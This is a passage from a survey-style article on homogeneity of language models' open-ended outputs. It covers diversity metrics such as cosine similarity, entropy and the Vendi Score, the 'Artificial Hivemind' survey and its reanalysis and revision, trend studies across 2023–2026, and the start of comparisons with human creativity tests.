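# Homogeneity of open-ended outputs within and across language models

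## What homogeneity means and how it is measured

Homogeneity, in research on large language models, is the tendency of models to give similar answers to requests that many different answers would satisfy. The standard illustration is a request for a metaphor about time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave this request to 25 models, 50 times each. The largest group of answers compared time to a river, and a smaller one compared it to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gave nearly the same request to 15 mostly newer models, and a river appeared in 604 of 750 answers (80.5%). The request does not call for a river, and the answers also compared time to a thief, a sculptor, a candle and a train, but far less often.

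Those numbers show two kinds of homogeneity. Within-model repetition occurs when a single model returns to the river metaphor each time someone repeats the request. Between-model similarity occurs when models from different companies also use that metaphor. Either can occur without the other. If one model always said river and another always said thief, each would repeat itself, but the two would differ. If every model drew on the same dozen metaphors, none would repeat itself much, but asking a second model would add nothing.

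The request itself has to be open-ended, meaning that it has many acceptable answers and no single correct one, but this boundary is not sharp. Jiang and colleagues showed 86 people 100 of their prompts, collected from real conversations with chatbots, and had three people rate each prompt. The majority called the prompt open-ended in 89% of cases. Asked how many reasonable answers a prompt had, the raters chose "more than 20" about 35% of the time and "fewer than 3" about 19% of the time, and people looking at the same prompt sometimes chose opposite ends of the scale. If a prompt has only three reasonable replies, fifty answers to it must repeat, whether people or models write them.

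### How a model draws an answer

A language model does not choose an answer as a whole. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws an end marker.

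The number $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose three tokens are possible and at $\tau = 1$ they have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so the model nearly always picks the most likely token. Raising it to 2 gives about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Top-p sampling then keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ and draws only from those. With $p = 0.9$ and the original probabilities, the third token is excluded. The time metaphors were generated with a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.9, which removes only the unlikely tail.

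A model can repeat an idea without repeating a sentence because the probability of an idea is the sum of the probabilities of all the sentences that express it. "Time is a river", "Time flows like a patient river" and thousands of similar sentences each have a small probability, but together they may add up to 80%. Much of the randomness in sampling then affects only the wording. Repeated draws will seldom match word for word, but all five of five draws will use the river metaphor in about a third of cases ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

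In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) had a model finish a story in which a man smells burning, sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At a temperature of 0.25, four of five endings were "It was a fire." At 0.8 the wording varied a little more, but every ending was still about the fire. At 1.1 some endings stopped making sense. Across a range of temperatures and three writing tasks, a count of distinct word sequences correlated more strongly with temperature (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91) than human ratings of diversity did (0.69 to 0.81). Tevet and Berant inferred that temperature mostly changes the wording of the text. The inference is indirect, and the models were of the GPT-2 era, but it fits the arithmetic above.

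To explain the 80%, researchers look at how models are trained. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn it into an assistant. Developers sometimes release the model from every stage, which lets researchers compare it with its earlier versions. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) sampled from each stage of one openly released model, OLMo-2-7B. Its stages are typical: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, a version trained on preferences between answers, and a final version trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

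### Wording, idea and type of idea

Claims that models "say the same thing" can refer to form or to content, which Tevet and Berant distinguish. In their example, the replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes give the same message in different words: "Not much", "It was pretty dull", "Very little, it was uneventful". They also observe that writers can easily vary the form while keeping the content fixed, but can hardly vary the content without changing the form. Repeated wording is therefore good evidence that ideas are repeated, but varied wording is poor evidence that they differ.

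A figure for the number of ideas in a set of answers means little unless one knows how finely the labeller sorted them. A sculptor, a weaver and an architect are three metaphors for time, but they are all of one type, in which time is someone who makes things. A river, a tide and an ocean are likewise all water. Someone who counts types will find less variety than someone who counts individual metaphors, and nothing in the answers settles which count is right. Schaeffer and colleagues label the tide and the ocean separately from the river, and note that a coarser labelling would merge them. They also recorded 49 distinct claims about time within the 604 river answers, such as that no moment can be kept, so a finer labelling would count 49 ideas where theirs counts one.

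Homogeneity has little to do with whether the answers are good. Variety is a property of a set, so a judge who rates answers one at a time can't assess it. All 604 river metaphors could earn full marks. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, pointed out that human ratings of quality fail to catch a model that copies sentences from its training data, since each copied sentence reads well. Poor quality can also distort ratings of diversity. In pilot tests by Tevet and Berant, people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets whose sentences were badly written, so the main experiment asked raters to rate quality first and then ignore it when rating diversity.

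### The measures

The oldest measures count repeated wording. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports both distinct-n and a version corrected for length, because long texts reuse common words and so score lower simply for being long. Since these measures compare only wording, five answers that use the same river metaphor in different words can score as high as five answers that use different metaphors.

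Embedding similarity tries to get at meaning. A separate model, the encoder, turns each answer into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way. $N$ answers form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, and the usual summary is the mean cosine over all of them. Some papers report one minus this mean and call it diversity, as *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) does for research ideas.

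A more direct approach is to sort the answers into groups that say the same thing and count the groups. Either people or a classifier trained on their judgments can do the sorting. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classifier that compares each new answer with all earlier ones and starts a new group when it finds no equivalent. The score is the number of groups divided by the number of answers. The method's weak point is the accuracy of the classifier, which Khoriaty and colleagues put at 79% for the one in common use. They also doubt that agreement with this classifier's labels shows any other measure to be valid.

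A count of groups treats an idea that occurs once like one that occurs six hundred times. The share of the commonest idea repairs this in the crudest way. Shannon entropy uses all the shares. If idea $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the answers, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \text{effective number of ideas} = e^{H}$$

The exponential makes the result easier to interpret, because an effective number of 3 means that the set is as varied as one with three equally common ideas. The number can still mislead on its own. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a value near 2 can come from two ideas of similar size or from one dominant idea and many rare ones. The value also depends on which answers are counted, even when the models and prompt stay the same. In their data, 132 of the 750 answers about time offered several metaphors. Counting every metaphor in every answer gives an effective number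 of 6.23. Counting only the 617 single-metaphor answers lowers it to 1.86 and raises the river's share to 85.1%.

Rao's quadratic entropy comes from ecology. It is the mean dissimilarity between two members of a set, each drawn at random:

$$Q = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} d(y_i, y_j)$$

With $d$ equal to one minus the cosine, $Q$ is again nearly the mean pairwise distance. It equals $\frac{N-1}{N}$ times that mean because it includes each answer's pairing with itself, at distance zero, which makes it only 2% smaller for fifty answers. The advantage of $Q$ is that it separates within-model repetition from between-model similarity. If all models contribute equally many answers, the pooled $Q$ equals the average $Q$ within models plus the spread between the models' average vectors. Over the twelve metaphor topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, the pooled value was about 0.34 and the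 within-model part about 0.19, which leaves roughly 0.15 between models.

Some measures estimate how many directions the vectors spread in, regardless of how far apart they are. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the answers' covariance matrix, after scaling them to sum to 1. The participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, serves the same purpose. The Vendi Score is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the pairwise similarity matrix divided by $N$, the number of answers. These measures can contradict the distance measures. Among the twelve topics, "time" had the most tightly packed answers within each model, yet it ranked among the most diverse by within-model effective rank, because the small scatter around the river answer pointed in many directions.

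Khoriaty and colleagues propose a measure that uses a base model instead of an encoder. The model reads the answers in sequence, and they measure how improbable the last answer is, in bits per byte, given the others. If the answers repeat, the last one is easy to predict. Gibberish would also be hard to predict, so they multiply the result by a coherence term that shrinks when the individual answers are implausible. The correction is imperfect. With one of their two base models, scrambled answers built on a few templates scored higher (0.29) than coherent answers built on a few ideas (0.19).

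### Five answers, worked through

For example, three of five answers to the time prompt might use a river, one a thief and one a weaver. If two answers with the same idea have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and two with different ideas have 0.7, then three of the ten pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and the other seven have 0.7.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas per answer | 3 / 5 | 0.6 |
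| Share of the commonest idea | 3 / 5 | 0.6 |
| Shannon entropy | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2) | 0.95 |
| Effective number of ideas | exp(0.95) | 2.6 |
| Mean pairwise similarity | (3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.7) / 10 | 0.76 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | (4 / 5) × (1 − 0.76) | 0.19 |
| Vendi Score | from the eigenvalues of the 5 × 5 similarity matrix | 2.0 |

The set contains three ideas, even though a mean similarity of 0.76 sounds close to uniform. Under these assumptions, the mean is $0.7 + 0.2s$, where $s$ is the fraction of pairs that share an idea, so it can only range from 0.7 for five entirely different metaphors to 0.9 for five rewordings of the river. At a mean of 0.8, half the pairs would share an idea, which is a lot of repetition but far from every answer being the same.

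The figure of 0.7 for different ideas is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues found in real answers. In responses that the survey team had shared with them, they measured pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. The median cosine was 0.72 when a clustering algorithm separated the ideas and 0.70 when a language model did so from the text alone. The 0.9 is only illustrative, and in practice the scores for same-idea and different-idea pairs overlap much more than the example allows.

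### How far to trust embedding similarity

Most published figures on homogeneity are cosine similarities, which a shared topic raises considerably even when the ideas differ. Answers to unrelated prompts have a median similarity of about 0.11, compared with about 0.70 for different ideas on one prompt. Answers to one prompt also tend to share a length, a language and a chatty register, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these raise the similarity too. Their evidence on style is weaker than their evidence on topic. Unrelated answers scored 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models, so a model's house style adds almost nothing when the topics differ. Whether it adds anything within a topic is unknown.

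They also measured how well cosine similarity predicts whether two answers share an idea. Given a random pair that shares an idea and a random pair that does not, the first has the higher cosine about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The cosine is therefore somewhat informative, but not enough to identify any particular pair as a repeat. A language model, rather than people, labeled which pairs shared an idea.

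The main test of measures against human judgments is still the one by Tevet and Berant. They had crowd workers write five different responses to a prompt, then pick one of the five and rephrase it five times. Each worker produced one set that varied in content and one that varied only in wording. A measure's score is the share of sets it correctly sorts into these two types, using the best possible cut-off.

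| Task | Distinct-n | Sentence embeddings | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a story | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Completing a three-word prompt | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Embedding-based measures judge variety of content much better than word counts do and come fairly close to people, especially in dialogue. But they all did substantially worse on a subset selected so that variety of wording carried no information about variety of content, which shows that part of their earlier success had come from wording. Khoriaty and colleagues later found that this subset was flawed because many of the rephrased responses were dramatic story endings, which already have low probability under a language model. The flaw chiefly affects measures that use a model's probabilities, including their own. A larger limitation is that the test is old. It used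 sets of five human-written responses and encoders from 2020, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that nobody has repeated it with current encoders, real user prompts and many answers per prompt.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a theoretical objection to cosine similarity in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*. They studied simple linear models of the kind used to recommend films, where training fits the product of two matrices, $A$ and $B^{\top}$. Under one common training objective, one can multiply the columns of $A$ by any nonzero factors and divide the matching columns of $B$ by the same factors. This changes the cosines but not the product or the predictions. In an extreme case, one choice of factors makes every item similar only to itself. The proof is sound for these models, but they only expect similar trouble in deep networks, and they did not compare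 any results with human judgments. They also suggest training on the cosine itself as a remedy. Developers of text encoders often do this, so the result is better read as a reason to check an encoder than to discard its output.

*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that, for single words, cosines from the encoder BERT understate the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgments. Encoders also differ in scale. On the same metaphors, the average similarity within a model was 0.805 with OpenAI's encoder and 0.831 with Google's, so a threshold such as 0.8 cannot be applied unchanged to both. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore bases its main results on categories of ideas and uses embeddings to check the broad pattern.

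Researchers can also ask a language model to rate how similar outputs are. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), such ratings agreed with expert annotators 80.6% of the time, though only on sentences about everyday situations. Schaeffer and colleagues consider these ratings circular because models tend to favour text that resembles their own. They instead had a model name the metaphor in each answer, which a reader can check against the text. When a second instance of the model relabelled 100 of the answers without seeing the first labels, its main label was among the original ones every time. This shows that two runs of the same model were consistent, but people might label the answers differently.

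Any measure of homogeneity needs a baseline, the level of similarity expected without the effect in question. The five answers' similarity of 0.76 is far above the 0.11 for unrelated prompts but only slightly above the 0.70 for different ideas on one prompt. A third possible baseline is the similarity of people's answers to the same request. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) argues that the usual measures omit this baseline, even though people's answers also converge. According to the paper, these measures can rank one set of model outputs as more varied than another, but they can't show how much more similar the outputs are than people's answers.

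## Surveys of many models on the same open-ended prompts

The request for a metaphor about time is one of 100 prompts in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, which won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025. They named the combination of within-model repetition and between-model similarity the "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer and colleagues published a critical reanalysis in September 2026, and the survey team posted a revised version of their paper on 6 October. The two groups agree on most of the numbers but disagree about what to compare them with and how to describe the answers to the time prompt.

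### Twenty-five models, fifty answers each

To find requests that people really make, Jiang and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. They kept English requests to GPT-4 models that were 15 to 200 characters long and not flagged in WildChat as toxic or harmful, which left 37,426. They then used GPT-4o to remove greetings and gibberish, tidy unclear wording, and classify each request by whether it had one best answer or many. The 26,070 requests classified as open-ended make up the dataset, Infinity-Chat. More than half are for creative writing of some kind, but many are ordinary, such as requests for a tip for managing coworkers, a headline for a recycling company, or a 30-word essay on global warming. Because of the filters, the results may not apply to long, detailed requests or to other languages.

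They chose 100 prompts from this dataset and gave each one to more than 70 models, 50 times per model. The main results cover 25 of these models, chosen for their size or strength within each model family. To measure similarity within a model, they used an OpenAI encoder to compute the mean cosine similarity between its 50 answers to each prompt. This mean exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-prompt pairs.

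The mean similarity between two different models, taken over all prompts, ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.88 with itself, 0.81 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.75 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, a model's responses resemble each other more than they resemble those of other models. Whether two models come from the same company is a poor guide to how similar they are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 0.76 with Claude 3 Opus, an earlier model from the same company, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max. The survey team warns that developers who collect training data from several models for more variety may get less than they expect.

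Some of the overlap was word for word, and in the most striking case two models returned identical text. Schaeffer and colleagues give little weight to such matches, because people also give identical answers when one answer dominates, as when they complete the phrase "as busy as a ...". Whether a match between models is surprising depends on how often people would match.

The 79% figure is for strong models. Across all the models in the survey, the share is about 70%, because small models repeat themselves less. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, it rises from 24% for the version with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 66% at 7 billion and 74% at 72 billion. Better models may be more uniform, or weak models may stray from the request more often, which would lower their similarity without adding worthwhile ideas. The survey did not examine the quality of these answers,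 so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Narrow prompts force repetition, but prompts that allow more answers drew only slightly more varied ones. Jiang and colleagues split the prompts into two groups using their human ratings of how many reasonable answers each prompt allows. Across 42 models, mean similarity was 0.800 for prompts where at least one of three raters chose "more than 20" and 0.837 for the rest. The split is crude, since a single rater could put a prompt in the first group, but narrow prompts can hardly explain all of the similarity.

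The exact wording of a prompt doesn't explain the similarity either. GPT-4.1 wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 of the prompts, and 42 models gave 20 answers to every version. Mean similarity was 0.821 between two answers to the same wording and only a little lower, 0.781, between an answer to the original and an answer to a paraphrase.

### One river and no second cluster

The survey opens with a plot of 1,250 time metaphors from the 25 models. Their embeddings have too many dimensions to draw, so the plot uses principal component analysis to show only the two directions in which they vary most. In the first version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues wrote that the answers "form just two primary clusters", one around time as a river and one around time as a weaver.

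Schaeffer and colleagues tested this description on two sets of answers. They collected 750 answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the survey team gave them another 2,150 from 43 of the survey's models. These 43 all have publicly released parameters and are a different selection from the 25 in the plot, so nobody has re-examined the plotted points. The survey's prompt also asked for a metaphor "involving" time, while the reanalysis asked for one "about" time. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried both wordings on 13 of their models, the pooled answers varied somewhat more with "involving", but the number of dense groups stayed the same.

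Their first objection is that a plot of two directions leaves out most of the variation. The top two directions account for only 18 to 19% of it in the survey's answers and 25 to 41% in the newer answers, depending on the topic and the encoder. Answers that are close together on such a plot may therefore be far apart in the full space.

They also ran clustering algorithms on the embeddings. A mixture model, which fits overlapping clouds of points and weighs the fit against the number of clouds, found 42 to 44 groups in the survey's answers. An algorithm that looks for dense regions found five, and one that looks for weak links in a network of neighbouring answers found four. The last two counts fell when Schaeffer and colleagues drew samples of 750 from the survey's answers, to match the size of their own set. On these samples the density algorithm found two or three groups and the network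 algorithm found one to three. Only the mixture model stayed well above two, and they acknowledge that it can split groups too finely when there are many dimensions. They attribute the low counts to coarser geometry in the survey's answers, which is plausible, but the clustering alone would not settle the argument.

A language model assigned the metaphor labels from the text alone, and these labels do settle the question. An answer that offers several metaphors counts once under each, so the upper rows of the table below add up to more than 100%.

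| Metaphor | 15 newer models | 43 models from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| River, among answers with one metaphor | 85.1% | 92.0% |
| Weaver or tapestry, among answers with one metaphor | 3.9% | 0.7% |

The weaver ranks third or lower among the metaphors in both sets. About half of the weavers in the survey's answers come from a single model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which responded to the prompt with long brainstorming lists. Each set has one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The newer answers contain 37 different metaphors and the survey's contain 144, of which 66 occur only in QwQ-32B-Preview's lists.

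Removing the second cluster makes the models look more alike. If half the answers used a river and half a weaver, two answers drawn at random would share a metaphor half the time. But 92% of the answers use a river, so two of them share that metaphor about 85% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this and say they dispute how the answers were described, not how concentrated they are.

As with the newer answers, the river answers vary more in what they claim about time. Those from the survey's models make 139 distinct claims, and a typical answer makes several. Whether that counts as variety depends on the user. A poet who wants a fresh image gets little from a hundred observations about rivers, but someone writing a eulogy might accept the river image and care about what the answer says about time.

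The tail matters to the reanalysis team because it affects which remedies might work. If models produced only river and weaver metaphors, adding a third would require changing the models themselves. Since rarer metaphors already appear in response to the plain prompt, a simpler change, such as rewording the request, might bring out more of them.

The rare metaphors are spread very unevenly across models. In the newer answers, 26 of the 37 metaphors appear only when a model lists several options, which just five of the 15 models do. Three Gemini models gave a list more than 80% of the time. Only 45 of the 132 lists in the data began with a river. The five OpenAI models never gave a list, so their users will see fewer of the rare metaphors than the pooled counts suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether every model can produce the same rare metaphors.

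### Why time is a favourable example

Schaeffer and colleagues fixed a list of twelve metaphor topics, including time, before collecting any answers. For each topic, a language model assigned one core idea to each of 100 answers spread across the 15 models. They repeated this with a second sample, and the table gives the averages. The last column is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of answers on a topic, derived from the pooled Rao's entropy they report.

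| Topic | Share of the commonest idea | Effective number of ideas | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 72% | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| Time | 68% | 1.6 | 0.70 |
| The Internet | 63% | 2.4 | 0.72 |
| Travel | 42% | 3.0 | 0.65 |
| Love | 41% | 3.3 | 0.62 |
| Friendship | 36% | 2.8 | 0.67 |
| Ambition | 30% | 3.8 | 0.69 |
| Silence | 24% | 4.0 | 0.66 |
| Food | 24% | 4.3 | 0.57 |
| Hope | 24% | 4.4 | 0.68 |
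| Beauty | 24% | 3.9 | 0.63 |
| Nature | 23% | 4.9 | 0.60 |

Of the twelve topics, only "change" has more concentrated answers than "time". The most common idea covers 39% of the answers on average across the topics, so generalising from the river example would overestimate how uniform models are. Still, 39% is a large share for one idea among 15 models from three companies. The effective numbers somewhat overstate how uniform the answers are, because they include only ideas shared by at least ten of the 100 answers.

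The table also shows that cosine similarity only loosely tracks the number of ideas. The most common idea has a 24% share for both hope and food, and the effective numbers of ideas are nearly equal, yet the mean similarity is 0.68 for hope and 0.57 for food. Answers on some topics are evidently closer together in the embedding space regardless of the ideas they contain. A similarity threshold of 0.8 therefore needs a baseline that accounts for the topic.

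### What different ideas already score

In the first version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of pairs of answers to different prompts, most of which score between 0.1 and 0.2. The reanalysis team found a similar median of 0.11. An average above 0.8 is very high by this baseline, since 0.8 lies at the 99.95th percentile of such pairs. But answers to the same prompt will score above the baseline just by staying on topic, even if their ideas differ. One of the baseline pairs, for example, consists of a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen.

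A fairer baseline compares answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt. This gives the median similarities of 0.72 and 0.70 reported earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues got the 0.72 by clustering the 43 models' answers to 50 of the survey's prompts. Their method is partly circular because the clusters and the similarities come from the same vectors. The 0.70 avoids this problem but is based on less data, with 100 answers to each of 15 prompts.

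Many of these pairs pass the survey's thresholds. The last row below gives the survey's own results under min-p, a sampling rule designed to increase variety. The survey's results with ordinary sampling are at least as high.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by clustering | 61% | 32% |
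| The survey's pairs, whatever their ideas | 81% | 61.2% |

So two answers can score above 0.8 even if one is about a river and the other about a thief. But the survey's pairs pass 0.8 1.9 times as often as the different-idea pairs from clustering (61.2 / 32) and 3.1 times as often as those from the language model (61.2 / 20). Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, but that a smaller effect remains.

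These percentages also allow a rough estimate of how large the surviving effect must be. Let $s$ be the fraction of the survey's pairs that share an idea, and $q$ the fraction of different-idea pairs that score above 0.8. Even if every pair with a shared idea passed 0.8, the total share above 0.8 would be $s + (1-s)q$. Setting this equal to 0.612 gives

$$s = \frac{0.612 - q}{1 - q}$$

which is 0.52 for $q = 0.20$ and 0.43 for $q = 0.32$. Since some pairs with a shared idea will fall below 0.8, the true fraction should be higher. On this reckoning at least two pairs in five share an idea, which is still a good deal of repetition.

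The estimate assumes that the table's rows are comparable, but they are only roughly comparable because they cover different prompts, models and sampling settings. It is also unclear what the 61.2% measures. The survey's text describes it as a share of pairs, but the caption of the figure showing it describes the values as averages per prompt. If the caption is right, the ratios of 1.9 and 3.1 compare different quantities, because a set of answers can average above 0.8 even when many of its pairs fall below 0.8.

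The right baseline varies by prompt. In the clustering version, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another, and it exceeded 0.8 on 11 of the 50 prompts. The baseline also depends on the models. Among the newer models' metaphors about time, the mean similarity over all pairs was only 0.70, although four in five of those answers used a river. Against a baseline of 0.70 to 0.72, these answers would seem to contain only different ideas. Cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence of whether answers share ideas, both when it is high, as the reanalysis shows, and when it is moderate, as its own data show.

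The new baseline of 0.70 may be too strict for two reasons. First, sorting ideas more finely raises it, because some pairs that a coarser sorting would treat as repeats then count as different. Second, it is based only on answers that models wrote, so it already includes any style they share within a topic. The comparison therefore leaves out this shared style, though many readers would call it homogeneity. Answers from people would show how much of the 0.70 is due to style, but the survey collected none.

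### How many models write the most similar answers

One of the survey's measures uses no threshold. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers from the 25 models, took the 50 most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. The count averaged about eight and exceeded ten for some prompts. If each model's answers were unlike those of every other model, all 50 would come from one model. Jiang and colleagues take the average of about eight as evidence that different models often produce nearly the same text.

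To judge a count of eight, one also needs the other end of the scale, the count to expect if the models were interchangeable. Schaeffer and colleagues worked this out. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 most similar answers would contain the same mix of models as 50 answers drawn at random from the 1,250. Any given model wrote 50 of the 1,250 answers and the others wrote 1,200, so the probability that a random draw misses the model altogether is

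$$\frac{\binom{1200}{50}}{\binom{1250}{50}} = \frac{1200}{1250}\cdot\frac{1199}{1249}\cdots\frac{1151}{1201} \approx 0.125$$

Each model therefore has a 0.875 probability of appearing in the draw. Summing over all 25 models gives an expected $25 \times 0.875 \approx 21.9$ models in the draw.

The observed eight lies between 1 and 22 and is closer to 1, so the models overlap but are far from interchangeable. It's hard to conclude more, because the 50 most similar answers are not a random draw, and Schaeffer and colleagues offer the 22 only as a rough guide. A proper baseline would be the count for 25 writers with different habits, which nobody has measured.

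The count may also miss some shared ideas. It covers only the 50 most similar answers, and a model that barely rewords its river metaphor can fill many of those places. Other models may use the same metaphor in looser wording and not appear at all, so the count can be low even if every model uses the same idea.

### The revision of October 2026

Jiang and colleagues released a revised version of the survey the month after the reanalysis. Its results are the same, including the 79%, the range of 0.71 to 0.82 and the average of about eight models, but the interpretation has changed. The revision describes two visually prominent regions in the plot instead of two primary clusters of time metaphors, so it no longer implies that the answers contain only two ideas. Pairs of answers to different prompts, previously the standard of comparison, are now included only to give readers a sense of the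 scale. The conclusion about remedies is also milder, presenting training as one component among others, whereas the first version called for solutions in how models are trained.

These changes concern the points criticized in the reanalysis, but the timing alone does not show that the reanalysis led to them, and the revised paper does not list it in its references. The revision is also uneven. Its discussion of limitations still refers to a river and weaver "dichotomy", and its abstract still calls the Hivemind effect "pronounced". The revised paper gives only the lower end of the scale for the number of models represented among the 50 most similar answers, where all 50 come from one model.

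### Change from 2023 to 2026

Newer models do not seem to repeat themselves less. The 15 models in the reanalysis are mostly more recent than the survey's, but their mean within-model similarity of 0.805 is in line with what the survey found on its own prompts. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compares 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, to test whether models from different companies have been growing more alike.

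Each model answered the survey's set of 100 requests from real users and took the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test of creativity in which the test-taker thinks of unusual uses for an everyday object such as a shoe or a hammer. Patel and colleagues used ten objects and instructed the models to give uses as original and unexpected as possible. They collected one answer per model and prompt, and embedded the whole list of uses for an object as a single text.

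The models came out in 27 different months. The team put these months in order, grouped them into nine periods of three, and compared models only with models from other providers in the same period. For each such pair they averaged one minus the cosine over all the prompts, so a smaller distance means more similar answers. They then fitted a straight line:

$$\bar d_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\, b_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

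Here $\bar d_{ij}$ is the average distance between models $i$ and $j$, $b_{ij}$ is the period number, from 1 to 9, $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the residual, and the slope $\beta$ is the average change in distance from one period to the next.

| | Alternate Uses Task | Real-user prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the first period | about 0.50 | about 0.34 |
| Distance in the last period | below 0.40 | just above 0.32 |
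| Slope per period | −0.01385 | −0.00167 |
| Change along the line over eight steps | −0.11 | −0.013 |

The distance fell by more than a fifth on the Alternate Uses Task and by about 4% on the real-user prompts, where most of the drop occurred from 2025 onward.

Some providers release many more models than others and could dominate such an analysis. To prevent this, Patel and colleagues drew one model per provider in each period, refitted the line, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The slope was negative every time on both sets of prompts, so the direction of the trend does not depend on which model represents each provider. But the procedure reuses the same answers, prompts and encoder, so it does not measure how much the slope would change with different ones.

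The fitted line is least reliable at its early end, because few models came out in 2023 and the pairs with the most influence on the fit are concentrated in the first periods. The periods also cover unequal lengths of time, since releases became more frequent, so the slope is not a yearly rate.

With one answer per prompt from each model, the study also cannot separate similarity between models from repetition within each model. Suppose two models each use the river metaphor 60% of the time. If their choices are independent, both will use it 36% of the time. If each later uses it 90% of the time, both will use it 81% of the time. Their answers have become more alike, although each model's most common metaphor is still the same. Several answers per prompt from each model would show whether the typical answers of different companies' models have become more similar or each model has only become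 more repetitive.

Patel and colleagues used only one encoder, the small open model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and did not measure how far apart different ideas lie in its space. Their distances therefore cannot be compared with the survey's similarities, which come from OpenAI's encoder. They also did not control for the length or style of answers. If newer models tend to write lists of similar length and layout, the encoder may place those lists closer together even when the suggested uses are no more alike. This is a particular risk in the Alternate Uses Task, where each embedding covers a whole list. The team lists response length, sentence structure and organisation among the things that later work should examine.

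Patel and colleagues found that the distance between language models' outputs fell substantially on one standard test. On the requests that people actually make, the fall was small enough that a modest change in how models format their answers might explain it. They suggest that language models are becoming less creative, but their measurements don't show this, because two models can both become more inventive and still grow more alike.

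## Comparisons with people, alone and with a model's help

People also compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the image from the Greek philosopher Heraclitus to modern linguistics, where time as motion is a standard example of an everyday metaphor. If most people would answer the request for a metaphor with a river, models that do so are reproducing a human habit, but if only a third would, the models are narrower than the people they learned from. Human answers to the same request would settle this, and the obvious comparison is the share of answers that use the most common metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers from crowdworkers for three prompts, but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

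For other open-ended tasks, researchers do have human answers, and some of these date from before chatbots were common.

### Three creativity tests

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three psychological tests to 102 people and 22 models. In the Alternate Uses Task, the test-taker lists up to ten uses for each of five objects. In Forward Flow, the test-taker starts from a word such as "candle" and writes the next word that comes to mind, then the word that follows from that one, about twenty times. In the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker lists ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. They chose these tests, which have a fixed list format, over stories because models that share habits of phrasing would look alike in a story even if their ideas differed.

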